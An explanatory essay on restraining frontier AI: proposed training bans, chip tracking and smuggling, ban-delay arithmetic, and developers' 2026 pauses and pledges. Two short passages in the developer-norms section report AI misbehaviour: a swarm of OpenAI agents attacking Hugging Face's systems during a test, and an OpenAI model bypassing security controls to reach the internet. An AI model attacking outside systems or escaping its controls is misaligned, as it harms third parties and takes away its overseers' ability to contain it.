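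In the regime he describes, governments forbid training runs above a computing threshold and gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They track new chips from the factory to ensure that only those data centres receive them, and they use monitoring equipment to check that nobody is running forbidden training. They also restrict research that would make powerful models cheaper to train or easier to train across scattered sites. Each government lets others verify what it is doing. Everyone can keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous.

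The plan focuses on training because a government cannot prove that it has deleted a model. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and a rival could not be sure that none survived. A government would then have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run the model.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The table gives some examples.

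| What happens | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers find much cheaper ways to train models | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, even without releasing it | Almost impossible |
| Someone publishes or steals such a model | Almost impossible |
| AI chips spread too widely to track | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants development to continue | Difficult |
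| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible |

These ratings are one advocate's judgement, but the pattern makes sense because a parliament can reverse a decision about inspections, while nobody can make researchers forget a method. If Barnett is right, governments should build the capacity to carry out a ban before most people agree that they need one. Sweden did roughly the reverse with smacking, as public opinion had been turning against it for years before the law.

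Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends acting early for that reason. This makes his warning hard to test, because someone could say in any year that the window was closing. But tracking chips is cheap compared with halting development, so a government could reasonably track them even if it thought Barnett was probably wrong.

### Chip export controls and smuggling

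The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data just slowly enough to fall outside the rules. The government restricted those chips too a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. The developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train the model that made it famous. Gun makers had exploited the narrow ban on bump stocks in the same way.

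Other chips reached China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, put the number smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its rules.

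If the central estimate is right, smugglers brought in more chips in a year than a developer needs to train one frontier model. But the chips probably went to many different buyers, and a developer can't easily train a model on chips spread across dozens of warehouses. Smuggling may therefore help people run dangerous models more than it helps train them, at least until distributed training improves.

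Governments can also loosen their own controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling two kinds of Nvidia chip to China. On the same day, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell one of them, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

None of this shows that the controls failed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that he thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but there is no comparable country to test this against. Barnett suggests building tamper-resistant devices into new chips to verify the chips' location, so that a smuggled chip would stop working.

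### How much time a ban would gain

Most of the bans described so far did some good by reducing total use, even if some of it moved elsewhere. With a dangerous AI capability, a single developer outside the ban may be enough to cause the harm, so it is more useful to measure how long the ban delays the first system with that capability.

Suppose a government stops the leading developer and nobody else. The follower eventually reaches the level at which the leader stopped, so

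months gained = follower's lag in months / follower's pace

where a pace of 1 means that the follower advances as fast as the leader did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models in general trailed the best models by about four months. If the follower keeps its pace, the ban gains 4/1 = 4 months. If it also halves the follower's pace, for example because it comes with tighter chip controls, it gains 4/0.5 = 8 months.

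Halving the follower's pace matters even more for capabilities that the leader had not yet reached.

| When the leader would have reached the capability | Delay if the follower keeps its pace | Delay if its pace halves |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of the ban | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6 months later | 4 months | 14 months |
| 12 months later | 4 months | 20 months |

In the last row, the follower has to make 16 months of progress at half speed, which takes 32 months instead of the leader's 12. Slowing everyone a little can therefore gain more time than stopping one company completely.

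Epoch AI's estimate describes open models in general, not any one dangerous capability. Open models might catch up sooner at hacking than at designing viruses, or the reverse. The followers' pace may also depend on the leader. Followers learn from the leader's published methods and from its models' answers, so they might slow down if the leader stopped. But they might speed up if the leader's researchers and investors joined them.

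### How developers' norms changed without a law

For most of 2026, American AI developers changed what they said and some of what they did, though no statute required it. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In threshold terms, Anthropic no longer promised to comply regardless of what others did.

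By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, though they did not ask for a pause itself.

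During a test that month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had also paused some of its riskier training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down, citing the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors, but said he did not want training to halt. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

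Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Anthropic had already promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees have, and Amodei says the accord encouraged similar steps.

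On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed making such commitments law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

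Developers have changed what they say they approve of more than what they commonly do. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during its delay. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

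### A norm, commercial interest or fear of liability

If a norm is forming, developers should be willing to make sacrifices to follow it and should think less of those who don't. There is some evidence of sacrifice. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The heads of both companies have an interest in describing their sacrifices as large, but losing weeks of training does set a developer back.

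Amodei also describes how disapproval might work. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is close to Bénabou and Tirole's idea of reputation, with scarce engineers as the audience. But thezvi points out that candidates may mention the practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits cared about it, though the mistake might still improve those companies' behaviour.

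Commercial interest could explain much of the same conduct. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that burden its competitors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Amodei's second essay came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares. The shares rose 16% on the day of the essay. Each new generation of models costs far more to train than the last, so a slower race could bring profits sooner. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is public and most people distrust the industry.

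Others doubt that the companies mean it. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

Fear of liability explains the evidence less well. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would ask for a law that protects companies that follow the rules. Amodei argues that compliance should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. But critics gained an argument in October, when the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state ones.

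Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could also face charges of running a cartel, which may be a more serious legal risk. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. A statute would remove that risk and reassure each company that the others were slowing down.

The motives are hard to separate because they all currently lead to the same action. They will lead to different actions if a competitor pulls ahead. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January, a promise outsiders can check. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, suggests that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. If so, the pauses of 2026 would resemble the compliance of Australian teenagers whose intention to stay off social media lasted only until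 they saw their friends return.

### The case for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably.

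The argument for restriction is that if nobody can reliably control a system more capable than people, the first serious mistake might be irreversible, and a law that punishes misuse would come too late. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to stop dangerous development everywhere, and eventually use it. They think making superintelligence safe might take decades of research.

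The condition of public support is unusual. Most bans last until a legislature repeals them, but this one would end only after its opponents had won the moral argument. Its supporters expect persuasion to remain necessary under the law, and they place that burden on the people who want to build the technology.

Public opinion appears to favour restrictions. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published in 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Sanders has said that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards and 73% fear it could threaten human survival, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), which does not name the pollsters. People who hold these views may not have thought about what they would give up under a ban. In November, American communities passed about 33 measures restricting data centres,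 but Landes notes that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

#### Less careful developers

Opponents argue that a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignores it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Based on the figures above, a ban on American developers alone might gain 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company caught up. The leading developer would then be outside American control.

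Supporters reply that they want an international ban. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust, and large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories. Barnett thinks that an agreement could start with the United States and China, which would each bring in their allies. The two governments have so far agreed on little more than a hotline for AI incidents. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state may sign a ban and cheat, so an international ban would answer the objection only if inspectors could see inside military data centres, where governments will least want them.

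Amodei's objection is also weaker against his own proposals than against a full ban. A delay of two or three months would use up only part of a 6- to 12-month lead, and thezvi thinks the lead is longer than that.

#### Lost benefits

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because of any long delay. Barnett and Scher accept that slower benefits are a drawback of their plan.

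Whether a ban is worth the delay in AI's benefits depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that AI brings equal benefits each year and that a catastrophe would destroy 100 years of them. A two-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points, and a 30-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers it by more than 30 points. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could therefore support a short pause and oppose a long one, while someone who thinks catastrophe is the likely outcome could support both.

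This calculation treats a benefit to someone born in 50 years as equal to one for a patient dying today, which many people would reject. It also leaves out the value of existing systems. Under Barnett's regime, doctors and scientists could keep using them, and developers could still train small or specialised models, so a ban would preserve some of the benefits. But restrictions on research might block useful work. The American bill's pause would forbid developers to modify covered systems. Read literally, that could stop them from fixing a safety problem.

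#### Definitions that age

Any legal definition of dangerous AI may soon be out of date. The sponsors' summary of the American bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas The Standard describes a ban on systems that surpass humans in most fields. This difference could determine whether the next generation of models is legal. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the July letter, believes developers are very close to AI that can outperform the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

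Computing thresholds are more precise but become outdated as training becomes more efficient. The American bill would let the new department adjust its threshold every year. If efficiency improved threefold in a year, the old threshold would be three times too high by the next revision. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, it would be 60 times too high. Each reduction would also bring smaller companies and university laboratories under the ban.

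OpenAI suggests setting capability thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A model that predicts text well also may not be good at making weapons.

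Amodei would rather block models that reach a specified capability without matching safeguards than limit computing, and he wants a regulatory agency to set the levels. An agency can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the officials under control. A law could partly address that objection by requiring the agency to publish its tests and letting developers appeal to a court.
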